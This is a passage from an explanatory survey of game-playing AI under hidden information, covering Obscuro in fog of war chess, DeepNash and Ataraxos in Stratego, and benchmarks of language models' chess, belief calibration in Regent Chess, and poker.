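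In fog of war chess, the common-knowledge set can exceed 10<sup>18</sup> positions. Suppose both sides spend their first eight moves advancing every pawn two squares, so that the pawns block each other, and then move their other pieces around behind them. Each side has 24 squares for its other eight pieces. One bishop can be on any of 12 light squares, the other on any of 12 dark squares, and the remaining six pieces on any squares left, which allows about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> arrangements. Neither player can see the other's arrangement, so about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> combinations are possible.

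Very different positions can belong to the same set. Zhang and Sandholm give a pair that arise after two moves by each side. In one, White has moved both knights and Black has advanced two pawns. In the other, Black's queen has crossed into White's half of the board. Nine steps of "I think that you think" connect them. It is unclear whether a program could check that two positions are connected without listing much of the set.

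### Playing in the fog

In fog of war chess, players see their own pieces and every square those pieces can legally move to. If something blocks a pawn, the pawn's owner knows it is blocked but not by what. Players always know which moves are legal, so they can't gain information by attempting illegal ones, as they can in Kriegspiel.

As in reconnaissance blind chess, a player wins by capturing the king, and nobody announces check. A player also wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move, which is a draw in ordinary chess. The game can continue even when only the two kings remain. A player whose king has two adjacent safe squares can hold the draw by choosing one at random and then moving back and forth between them, because the king would capture an approaching enemy king half the time.

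Randomizing matters from the second move. If White opens by advancing the c-pawn two squares and Black replies with the d-pawn, White can play the queen to a4, where it attacks Black's king along an open diagonal. Black may not know the queen is there, and if Black doesn't block the diagonal, White takes the king on the next move. But if White always played this way, Black would always block. According to Zhang and Sandholm, White should usually develop a knight and occasionally try the queen move. No single reply by Black deals with both the threat to the king and the threat to the d-pawn, and White gains almost a pawn on average.

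They add that a player with a predictable strategy would in effect let the opponent play ordinary chess. Nothing in fog of war chess is random except the players' own choices, so an opponent who could predict every move would always know where every piece was, whereas a poker player who never randomizes still has private cards.

### How Obscuro chooses a move

Zhang and Sandholm built their first fog of war program in 2021. It reached a rating of about 2000 on chess.com, but lost 9–1 to the site's top player, often after gaining a large advantage. Obscuro, which they introduced in 2025 and described in a revised paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, goes through these steps on each turn:

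1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen. In one sample of 1,000 games, this list averaged 17,264 positions.
2. It takes the game tree left over from its previous turn and, if fewer than 256 of the possible positions are in it, adds others at random.
3. It drops the positions that it knows the opponent has ruled out.
4. It computes an approximate equilibrium for the remaining tree, using a fast version of counterfactual regret minimization.
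5. It extends the tree where either player seems likely to go, and returns to step 4 until time runs out.
6. It picks a move, with limited randomness.

Step 3 replaces the common-knowledge set. In the number game, a player who knows that the number is 4 or 5 also knows that the opponent must be considering either 3 and 4 or 5 and 6. The equivalent of Obscuro's rule would keep 3 to 6 and drop the rest. The player knows 3 and 6 are wrong but must keep them because the opponent may consider them possible.

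This allows the program to bluff, because the positions it considers include some that only the opponent thinks possible. The 2021 program also kept track of these, but it fixed in advance what it would have done in them. Obscuro works out its moves for those positions together with its actual move. In three-card poker, this is like choosing how often to bet with the 3 while holding the 1, since each choice affects what the opponent can infer from a bet.

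Obscuro's handling of the positions added in step 2 is a weakness. It has no earlier calculation of what the opponent knows in these positions, so it assumes the opponent sees the whole board. It also picks them at random, regardless of how likely they are. Zhang and Sandholm suggest that a model of the opponent's behaviour could improve this.

Step 5 adapts growing-tree search from Student of Games, an earlier program for games with and without hidden information. In Obscuro's search, one player tries unexplored moves while the other keeps to its current strategy, then they swap roles. This avoids spending time on positions that neither player is trying to reach. With five seconds a move, the tree grows to about a million positions and extends almost 11 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately.

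At the end of each line, Obscuro uses Stockfish's neural network to score the position as if both players could see every piece. Ignoring what each player knows would be a serious flaw in poker. Zhang and Sandholm argue that it matters less in fog of war chess because the main consideration is usually how many pieces each side has left, and hidden information changes quickly.

In the last step, Obscuro randomizes among at most three moves, and only if it calculates that its strategy is at least as good as its estimate from before the turn. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability. The diagonal to the king affects its first move as White. Over 10,000 games, it advanced the d-pawn two squares 66 per cent of the time, the c-pawn 30 per cent and the e-pawn only 2 per cent, although the e-pawn is as popular as the d-pawn in ordinary chess.

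### Results against programs and people

| Opponent | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program | 1,000 | 834 | 33 | 133 | 85.1% |
| Players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| Top-ranked player, rated 2318 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% |

Obscuro ran on an ordinary six-core desktop computer for the human games. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move, the most common time limit for this game on chess.com. Zhang and Sandholm kept 100 of the 117 games, removing those affected by disconnections, players who left early, or opponents who were clearly losing on purpose.

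Obscuro won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player, which would be very unlikely between equals. With so few games, the margin is much less certain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Obscuro's chance of winning a game runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. The match also does not show how strong people might be with more time, though Zhang and Sandholm note that few people play slow games of fog of war chess. Together, the results refute the claim that AI plays badly whenever information is hidden, at least for a game that people play competitively.

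Some of the wins depended on deception. In one game against the top player, Obscuro was losing and sent its queen around the edge of the board towards the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. If the opponent had seen the plan, they could have stopped it or attacked the undefended king, but they did neither and lost. In a self-play game, Obscuro used a bishop to capture a defended piece. Obscuro's queen was not protecting the bishop, but it was hidden and might have been, so the other side could not recapture without risking its own queen.

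Even excellent players lose pieces suddenly in this game. Most of the 20 games against the top player were decided when one side lost material because it did not know where an opposing piece was. Zhang and Sandholm think strong play partly means taking such risks when the odds are good, so an apparent blunder may have been a reasonable gamble. In 10,000 games between two copies of Obscuro, ten ended within six moves per side, all because one copy failed to guard against an early queen attack on its king.

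### Why beating people does not settle exploitability

Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2021, using a coin game, that dropping positions can make a strategy worse. A referee tells one player, but not the opponent, a number from 1 to 100. Both players choose heads or tails, and the opponent wins one unit if the choices match and loses one if they don't. The number doesn't affect the payoffs, so the player should choose heads half the time.

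Suppose the player's starting strategy chooses heads 52 per cent of the time, whatever the number is. An opponent who always plays heads then wins 0.04 a round on average. The player now reconsiders the strategy for the number 37 alone, treating the other 99 as fixed. Switching to tails whenever the number is 37 helps a little, because it reduces the overall share of heads from 52 per cent to about 51.5.

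But the same reasoning applies to every other number. The correction would be sensible if made only once, but a player who makes it each time will always choose tails, and an opponent who notices wins every round.

The problem did not appear in any ordinary game they tried. They started with deliberately flawed strategies for small versions of poker, Liar's Dice and other games, and exploitability fell in all nine cases. In Kuhn's three-card poker, it fell from 0.0124 to 0.0015. Exploitability rose only in a coin game based on the number example, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. These results are reassuring, but they cover only the 2021 method in games small enough to solve completely.

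Obscuro changes the method and starts without a strategy for the full game. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that it still lacks a worst-case guarantee, but argue that improving on the rough strategy from the previous turn should usually help. They rejected a safer version of the technique because it would keep the program too close to that rough strategy and prevent long bluffs.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) makes a similar trade by adding search without a theoretical guarantee to a program for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game with hidden hands and decks. The search made the program much stronger. DeepStack's guarantee doesn't fully cover the program that played the professionals either, because that program considered only a few bet sizes so that it could play at human speed.

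Match results don't show how much a program could lose to an opponent that targets its weaknesses. Slumbot and Act1, two older poker programs, were almost level when they played each other, yet Moravčík and colleagues found that their simple exploiting program could win 4.02 big blinds per hand from Slumbot and 3.302 from Act1. The same program lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand to DeepStack. This is better evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit than any margin over professionals, although a cleverer exploiter might do better.

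Zhang and Sandholm tested Obscuro against people, their earlier program, altered versions of itself and an opponent that moved at random. Wang and colleagues had trained an opponent to beat KataGo, but Zhang and Sandholm did not train one to beat Obscuro. The closest they came was splitting the match with the top player over two days, so that the player could study the first ten games overnight. Nobody could expect one person to find a hidden flaw that way, so the 16–4 result doesn't show how exploitable Obscuro is.

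### What visible chess contributed

Zhang and Sandholm also removed or replaced parts of Obscuro one at a time and had the full program play each altered version, with five seconds a move.

| Change to the opponent | Games | Full Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| A simple evaluation function instead of Stockfish's network | 1,000 | 81.9% |
| No special limits on randomizing | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Own moves fixed in positions that only the opponent considers possible | 1,000 | 58.0% |
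| Both players explore when the tree grows | 10,000 | 53.3% |
| All of the opponent's possible viewpoints start with equal weight | 10,000 | 53.3% |

A player of this game needs to randomize, but Obscuro has only seconds to compute its probabilities, and many of the small ones are errors that more time would remove. Ignoring them avoids bad moves, which explains the result in the second row. Doing so could also make Obscuro more predictable, a weakness that a match between two versions of the same program is unlikely to expose.

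Chess knowledge had the largest effect. The simple evaluation function, which would do badly in ordinary chess, counted only the difference in pieces and the number of squares each side could see. With the rest of the program unchanged, the version using Stockfish's network beat the version using this function by a wide margin. Skill learned on a fully visible board was therefore very useful on a hidden one, as part of a larger system.

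Reconnaissance blind chess provided the reverse comparison. Four programs all used Stockfish but handled hidden information differently, and they got very different results. Strength at ordinary chess therefore helps, but it predicts little unless one also knows how a system handles hidden information.

The simple version of Obscuro scored 55.0 per cent over 10,000 games against the 2021 program, which used an earlier version of Stockfish. Its better reasoning about hidden pieces more than made up for its much worse chess knowledge. The 2021 experiments also included a program that considered hidden information for only one move and then let Stockfish search as if everything were visible. That program could never bluff, and it lost 59.5–40.5 to the full 2021 program.

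Obscuro avoids the worst of the averaging error that affected invisible chess. Within its search tree, each player has to choose one strategy for all the positions that look alike. Only the scores at the end of the tree are calculated as if the players could see everything, and by then the search has accounted for several moves of uncertainty. More thinking time helps, but with diminishing returns. Obscuro scored 56.4 per cent with an eighth of a second against a version with a sixteenth, and 52.3 per cent with sixteen seconds against a version with eight.

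This progress was possible because fog of war chess is similar enough to ordinary chess for programs to use a ready-made evaluation function, and because the list of possible positions usually fits in a computer's memory. Zhang and Sandholm expect more complex games to lack one or both of these advantages, and expect that programs for them will need to learn their own evaluation functions.

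## Stratego and learned beliefs about hidden pieces, 2022 to 2026

Obscuro relied on a ready-made evaluation function and a manageable list of possible positions, and Stratego has neither. Stratego programs before 2022 played at about amateur level, and the list of possible positions is far too long for any computer to store.

### Forty secret pieces a side

Stratego players take turns on a ten-by-ten board with two impassable lakes in the middle. Each player arranges 40 pieces in secret on the nearest four rows. The opponent can see where the pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board. The Marshal has the highest rank but loses if the Spy, the weakest movable piece, attacks it. Bombs never move, and they defeat any attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy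 Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move.

Allowing for identical pieces, such as the eight Scouts and six Bombs, a player can arrange the 40 pieces in about 1.4 × 10<sup>33</sup> ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure of 10<sup>66</sup>, which counts both players' arrangements together. Play narrows the possibilities slowly. A piece that moves can't be a Bomb or the Flag, but a player usually has to fight a piece to identify it.

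Poker methods become impractical at this scale. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) explains that these methods divide their computing time among all the private situations that public information allows. That is manageable in Texas hold'em, but in a game with no public information, it would mean solving the whole game at every move.

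### DeepNash

DeepNash, built by Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, chooses its moves with a neural network, without search and without explicitly estimating what the hidden pieces are. The network receives the program's own pieces, the types that each enemy piece could still be, and the last 40 moves, and it gives a probability for every move. DeepNash learned to arrange and move its pieces by playing itself, with no human games to copy.

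In self-play, players who need to randomize can keep adjusting to each other's latest strategy without settling, as in the flank game. Counterfactual regret minimization solves this problem by averaging strategies, which is easy with a table of numbers but awkward with a neural network.

DeepNash's learning method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, penalises each player for departing from a reference strategy, which slows the cycle of each player adapting to the other. With the penalty, the players settle on a stable pair of strategies, though not yet the equilibrium of the game without it. The method then makes this pair the new reference and repeats the process.

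Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Both players start with a reference strategy that chooses heads 99.9 per cent of the time, and they settle at 90 per cent heads for one and 26 per cent for the other. Repeating the calculation with these results as the new reference strategies gives about 47 and 39 per cent, and repeating it again gives about 48 and 50 per cent.

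DeepNash won at least 97 per cent of its games against each of eight earlier programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in both the site's 2022 and all-time rankings.

DeepNash also learned to bluff. In one game it chased an enemy Colonel with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces. The opponent apparently mistook the Scout for the Marshal and brought up the Spy to ambush it, and the Scout captured the Spy. In another game DeepNash had lost a Major and a Colonel, while its opponent had lost no piece ranked Major or higher. But DeepNash had identified most of the opponent's strong pieces and had revealed none of its own remaining strong pieces. Its network estimated a 70 per cent chance of winning, and it won.

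The 2022 blog post *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, by Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, went too far in announcing that AI had mastered the game. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that a program might repeat. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

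Sokota and colleagues built a rival to DeepNash, so they have a stake in the comparison, but the championship record doesn't depend on their judgement. They proposed a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Why the steps and the penalty shrink together

Their own program, Ataraxos, introduced in 2025, combines self-play with search. A setup network arranges the 40 pieces one square at a time, choosing each piece based on those already placed. A move network gives a probability for each move and predicts the game's result, like the policy and value outputs of AlphaZero. The setup network supplies the starting positions for self-play, and both networks learn from the results. When a test run used random setups instead, the move network became much weaker, partly because it learned to expect enemy pieces in random places.

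Like DeepNash, Ataraxos trains with a penalty for departing from a reference strategy, a technique called regularization. The move network's reference strategy is to pick a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The penalty and the size of each network update start large and shrink together during training.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, provide the theory behind this. They prove that, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, learning with a fixed penalty settles down if

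step size ≤ penalty weight / L²

where L limits how sharply a change in one player's strategy can alter the other's payoffs. With no penalty, ordinary gradient learning, in which each player keeps adjusting in the direction that most improves its result, circles or diverges at any step size.

In the earlier game with two flanks and one guard, L is 1, so the step can be as large as the penalty weight. The table shows where learning would settle with a coin toss as the reference strategy for both players.

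| Penalty weight | Largest step the proof allows | Steps guaranteed to halve the error | Attacker strikes A | Defender guards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 53% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 70 | 39% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | About 6,900 | 34% | 67% |
| Equilibrium, no penalty | – | – | 33% | 67% |

A large penalty makes learning fast and stable but leaves both players too close to choosing every option equally often, while a small one brings them near the equilibrium but guarantees stability only if the steps are tiny. A program can therefore start with a large penalty and large steps to make quick progress, then shrink both as it needs more precision. If only the penalty shrank, the players could go back to endlessly reacting to each other's changes in strategy.

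The proof covers exact calculations with a fixed penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that Ataraxos's networks approach an equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues had to find out by experiment how quickly to reduce the penalty. The program remained underdeveloped when they reduced it too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but then randomized too little to keep learning and was often easy to exploit.

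Other experiments suggest that learning with hidden information requires fewer specialized techniques than researchers had assumed. Rudolph and colleagues did more than 7,000 training runs on five large games for which they could calculate exploitability exactly. Methods designed for hidden information, including neural-network versions of regret minimization, did no better than general-purpose policy gradient methods, which make a move more likely when it leads to good results.

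### Learning what the hidden pieces might be

Once the setup and move networks were ready, Sokota and colleagues had them play more games and used these to train a belief network. At each position, this network receives only the information available to one player and predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The game program stores each piece's true identity, which provides the correct answer for every prediction.

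The belief network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, and each prediction depends on the earlier ones. Suppose only a Marshal and a Scout remain hidden, and either could be on either of two squares. Predicting each square separately would produce two Marshals or two Scouts half the time. When the network predicts them in sequence, it can assign the remaining piece to the second square. Penumbra's summary of possible boards lost this kind of connection between pieces. Ataraxos draws many complete predictions to get a sample of likely boards without listing all the possible ones.

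These beliefs rest on the assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos, so an opponent with different habits could mislead the program. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it cope with unfamiliar positions.

### Search as one more learning step

Before each move, Ataraxos draws likely boards from the belief network and tries its candidate moves on them. The move network plays both sides for up to 40 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and then estimates who is winning. With the settings used for its main match, Ataraxos ran 1,000 of these playouts and took about 1.26 seconds a move.

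A chess program would then play the move with the highest average value. Ataraxos instead treats the averages as results from one more round of training and updates its move probabilities for this decision only. The new probabilities maximise

average value − 0.02 × D(network) − 0.002 × D(random)

where each D measures how far the new probabilities are from those of the move network or the random reference. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Suppose the network would play move A 60 per cent of the time and move B 40 per cent, and the random reference treats them equally. If the playouts value A at 0.10 and B at 0.12, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, Ataraxos now plays A 37 per cent of the time and B 63 per cent. It favours B but remains unpredictable.

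Ataraxos avoids the computation that poker-style search requires by relying on its move network's existing strategy for situations it isn't in. It uses all its computing time on the actual decision.

Sokota and colleagues rated versions of the program with different kinds of search.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Search with the learned beliefs | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2148 |
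| Search with learned beliefs but no penalty for departing from the move network | 1733 |

The learned beliefs added about 70 points, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. A gap of that size would normally mean scoring 60 per cent against the version without them. The program was strong even without search, so most of its skill came from self-play.

The version in the last row almost always chose the move with the highest average, as a chess program would, and it played far worse than the network did without any search. The opponent in its playouts had all the move network's quirks, so it learned to exploit quirks that other opponents didn't have. This is good evidence that a standard part of chess programs can weaken play when pieces are hidden, even if the program has good beliefs about them.

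The search imitates a single update, so extra computing time can improve it only up to a limit. Sokota and colleagues suggest that ideas from Zhang and Sandholm's search for fog of war chess might remove this limit.

### A match against the most successful player

Pim Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks in 2025, winning one, drawing four and losing 15. Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85 per cent. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been less than three in 10,000. The games weren't independent, however, because Niemeijer could learn from one to the next.

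Ataraxos could not adapt to its opponent. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an online archive of the games, notes that Niemeijer knew its strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. He also received extra money for each win or draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had helped develop DeepNash, thought that being unable to adapt was a large handicap for Ataraxos.

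Ataraxos then played people attending the 2025 world championship and won 38 of 40 games. These opponents varied more, so the result is better evidence that Ataraxos can handle different styles than that it can beat the best players.

Players said the AI's pieces were hard to identify from their movements. It used some common bluffs less often than people do, but tried others that people consider too risky. In Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, lead researcher Sokota says, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it". Each bluff then becomes less effective, so a player has to bluff the right amount.

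Niemeijer's 20 games were a better test for exploitable weaknesses than DeepNash's anonymous games. As with Obscuro, though, the researchers did not report training an opponent to find such weaknesses. They have published their code, so others could train one.

### Lower cost and other games

Sokota and colleagues put the cost of the final training runs for Ataraxos at less than $8,000. They estimate that DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train, based partly on a DeepMind researcher's memory of how long it took. Ataraxos also learned from far fewer games, about 160 million compared with 5.5 billion for DeepNash, so faster software explains only part of its lower cost.

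The researchers trained separate versions for three other games. Barrage Stratego gives each player only eight pieces. The belief network was not ready at first, so the program began without search.

| Barrage opponent | Program | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | Without search | 29 | 4 | 17 |
| Sébastien Crot, ranked third | Without search | 36 | 2 | 12 |
| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | Without search | 26 | 3 | 21 |
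| Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | With search | 31 | 5 | 14 |

The first series against Niemeijer was close enough that the result could have been luck. The second was more convincing, especially since he had already played 50 games against a program that arranged its pieces the same way.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Ataraxos set records with two, three, four and five players, averaging 24.65 out of a possible 25 points with two players and 24.41 with five. The method can therefore handle hidden information among partners, but Hanabi doesn't test deception, because nobody gains by misleading a teammate.

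Ataraxos beat the two strongest earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game in which one player competes against two partners. It played no humans, so these results do not show superhuman play.

### What a simulator makes possible

Sokota and colleagues conclude that large amounts of hidden information no longer prevent AI from performing well. They expect practical systems for many strategic problems, provided someone can build a fast, accurate simulator of each one.

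Ataraxos depends on its simulator at every stage. Self-play took 208 billion simulated moves. The simulator also reveals the hidden pieces, which the belief network needs to learn, and lets the search start from any guessed board. A negotiator has no such simulator, and can't replay a meeting millions of times or look up what the other side was really thinking.

MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* summarises an Ars Technica article, which similarly objects that board games have fixed rules and clear winners, while negotiations, markets and wars usually don't. The Ataraxos team replies that people tackling any real problem also begin by building a simplified model of it. That is fair, but if a real opponent can do something that the model leaves out, self-play will never produce it and the belief network will never learn to predict it.

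Ataraxos largely refutes the claim that AI plays games badly when information is hidden. Stratego hides far more than poker or fog of war chess, and Ataraxos beat the game's most successful player without using an evaluation function from a fully visible game. But each version of Ataraxos learned only one game, and none of those games has a fully visible board. Its success therefore doesn't show whether a system good at chess or Go would also be good at a game with hidden pieces.

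## Language models in games with hidden state and deception, 2025 to 2026

Obscuro and Ataraxos rely on software built for the game they play. General language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, read a description of the game and write a move, both as text. Obscuro lists the positions that fit what it has seen, but a language model has to work these out from the text, and it has no equilibrium solver to calculate how often to bluff. Ataraxos practised Stratego for about 160 million games, whereas a language model may first encounter a new variant when it reads the rules.

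A language model that loses a hidden-information game may have lost track of the board, reasoned badly about what it couldn't see, or played chess badly. Results on ordinary chess help separate these causes.

### Ordinary chess

Language models were poor at chess in 2025. *LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Only models that reason at length before answering won more often than they lost. The others won fewer than one game in 100 on average and lost 72 per cent of their games by failing to follow the instructions. Against a chess engine, the strongest model, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, earned a rating of about 758.

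The best models have since improved a great deal. One developer's ranking, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, estimates models' ratings on Lichess, a popular chess site. It lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Maia-1100, a program that imitates an average human player, is rated 1628. At these ratings, Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 97 per cent against Maia-1100.

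These ratings are rough. Gemini 4 Carbon's is based on 13 games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2038 to 2449. The chessbenchllm developer also expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting repeated mistakes.

Chess ratings are also a poor guide to a model's general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1643, well above the 1148 of GPT-5.4, from 2026. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 on its high reasoning setting but 623 on medium.

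Memorised openings may help some models. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this by using 100 new positions from games that began with six random moves by each side. When the test came out in December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40 per cent of the positions. Five human players each tried a sample of 20, and the best two solved 75 per cent.

### Playing without a board

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep track of a position. In the blindfold version, a model received the moves so far as a long conversation, but no picture or description of the board. No information was hidden in the game-theory sense, because the moves are enough to work out where every piece stands.

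The table shows results for four reasoning models on the same 1,000 positions when they were not given a list of legal moves. A "top-three" move is one that Stockfish ranks among the best three.

| Model | Legal moves with a board | Legal moves blindfold | Top-three moves with a board | Top-three moves blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 21.5% |
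| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% | 36.0% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% | 23.7% | 10.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the board but often got it wrong, especially in long games. In blindfold play, giving Doubao a list of the legal moves raised the share of its moves that ranked in the top three from 12.9 to 32.1 per cent, close to the 39.1 per cent it reached with both the list and a board. Much of its trouble therefore came from losing track of the position.

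By contrast, GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, made about as many legal moves blindfold as with a board. Liu and colleagues found that it mostly continued from the last move in the conversation, as if guessing.

These are 2025 models. No model in ChessArena could beat Maia-1100, while the leading models of late 2026 are rated above it on chessbenchllm. But chessbenchllm shows models the current board on every turn, so we can't tell from its ratings whether newer models are better at tracking a position on their own.

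### Regent Chess

In Regent Chess, the only hidden information is which piece on each side is the Regent. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king starts in this role, but from the fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer it to another piece before making a normal move, and can do so again 15 moves later.

The rules allow deception. The software announces check whenever an enemy piece attacks the original king, even if that king is no longer the Regent. A player can ignore a harmless check, or respond to it to keep the opponent believing the king matters.

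On each turn, Joshi gave the language model the board, its own past moves and the location of its own Regent. The model replied with a move and a set of probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. It could name several pieces and leave some probability for the rest. The software logged every transfer, so after the game Joshi could compare each set of probabilities with the enemy Regent's actual location.

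The probabilities made it possible to measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the guesses it makes with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Joshi also used the Brier score, which measures the error in each probability:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. If the enemy has 12 pieces left, a player with no idea which one is the Regent could give each a probability of 1/12.

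| Probability given to a piece | Score if it is the Regent | Score if it is not | Average if the true chance is 1 in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.457 |
| 1/12 | 0.840 | 0.007 | 0.076 |

The confident guess scores much better when it is right, but its average score is six times worse if the piece is no more likely than the others to be the Regent. A player who doesn't know which piece is the Regent therefore does best by reporting that uncertainty.

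### One right in 62

Joshi ran most of the tests on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model. In 62 cases, the model captured a piece that it had just said was at least 50 per cent likely to be the Regent. A well-calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times on average, but the model was right once. It was right in none of the 22 cases in the first batch of games and one of the 40 in a second batch that Joshi ran as a check.

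Its average Brier score for all captures in the first batch was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for a uniform guess, which gives every remaining enemy piece the same probability. Joshi points out that a piece an opponent leaves open to capture is less likely than average to be the Regent. This helps explain why so few captures were right, but a good player would have allowed for it and been less confident.

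The model also did worse than a uniform guess when Joshi scored its beliefs on every turn, not only at captures. That comparison excludes the first few moves, when the rules guarantee that the king is still the Regent.

The model could win despite a false belief. In one game it gave two squares a 70 and a 20 per cent chance of holding the Regent, and a third square no chance. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the Regent. Its moves may often have had little to do with its stated beliefs. In the 91 captures that Joshi checked, the model had listed the captured piece as a possible Regent only 24 times, about as often as expected by chance.

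Joshi ran smaller tests of four other configurations. The chess scores in the table come from Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for AI competitions, and are on a different scale from the Lichess ratings above. The output limit is the maximum length of the model's response, in tokens (short pieces of text).

| Model | Output limit | Kaggle chess score | Correct high-confidence captures | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
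|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | – | 1 of 62 | 2% | 0–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 623 | 2 of 14 | 14% | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,096 | 1258 | 7 of 24 | 29% | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16,384 | 1258 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,096 | 1367 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 22–79% |

The better chess players have higher rates, but the last four intervals all overlap, so their order could be due to luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro's four out of eight would even indicate good calibration if its stated confidence was usually just above 50 per cent. The main result therefore may not apply to stronger models.

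### Was hidden information to blame?

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is also very bad at ordinary chess. Its rating on chessbenchllm is 193, below the 400 given to a program that moves at random. The rating is low partly because only 88 per cent of the model's first attempts at a move were legal, and a second illegal attempt on the same turn loses the game.

Joshi ran a control in which the same model played ordinary chess against the same opponent, with the same instructions for its answers. The table shows how often the model returned both a valid move and a valid set of probabilities.

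| Game | Model's moves 1–25 | Model's moves 26–50 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 85.8% | 65.7% | 20.1 points |
| Regent Chess | 85.6% | 47.8% | 37.8 points |

Long games caused problems even when nothing was hidden, but hiding the Regent seems to have made the problems worse. The control measures only whether the answers were usable, so it doesn't show that hidden information caused the overconfidence.

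The model might simply be overconfident about everything. In a separate benchmark of 15 models, it was the worst calibrated by a wide margin. Joshi replies that general overconfidence would appear everywhere, whereas 99 per cent of the gap between the model and a uniform guess came from its high-confidence captures. This reply is weak because the Brier score squares each error. A wrong guess at 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.0025 for one at 0.05, so a few confident mistakes would dominate any overconfident model's score.

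It is also unclear how well any player could have done. The model played every game against the same simple program, which followed fixed rules and took no account of the model's beliefs. Once the program had transferred royal status, the new Regent was fairly easy to predict, and was among a predictor's top three choices 83 per cent of the time. But the timing of the transfers was close to random. None of the predictors Joshi tried, including a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat a uniform guess once the rules no longer revealed the answer.

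The experiment is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of an inability to infer hidden facts, because the model claimed to know which piece was the Regent when it may have been impossible to tell.

### Poker against a near-equilibrium opponent

Poker offers a clearer standard of good play because specialised programs already play close to an equilibrium. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against one of these programs, GTO Wizard AI. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools. They adjusted the results for luck, making them as precise as unadjusted results from about ten times as many hands.

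Every model lost at poker. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. An agent that folded at every opportunity lost about 65, and GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136.

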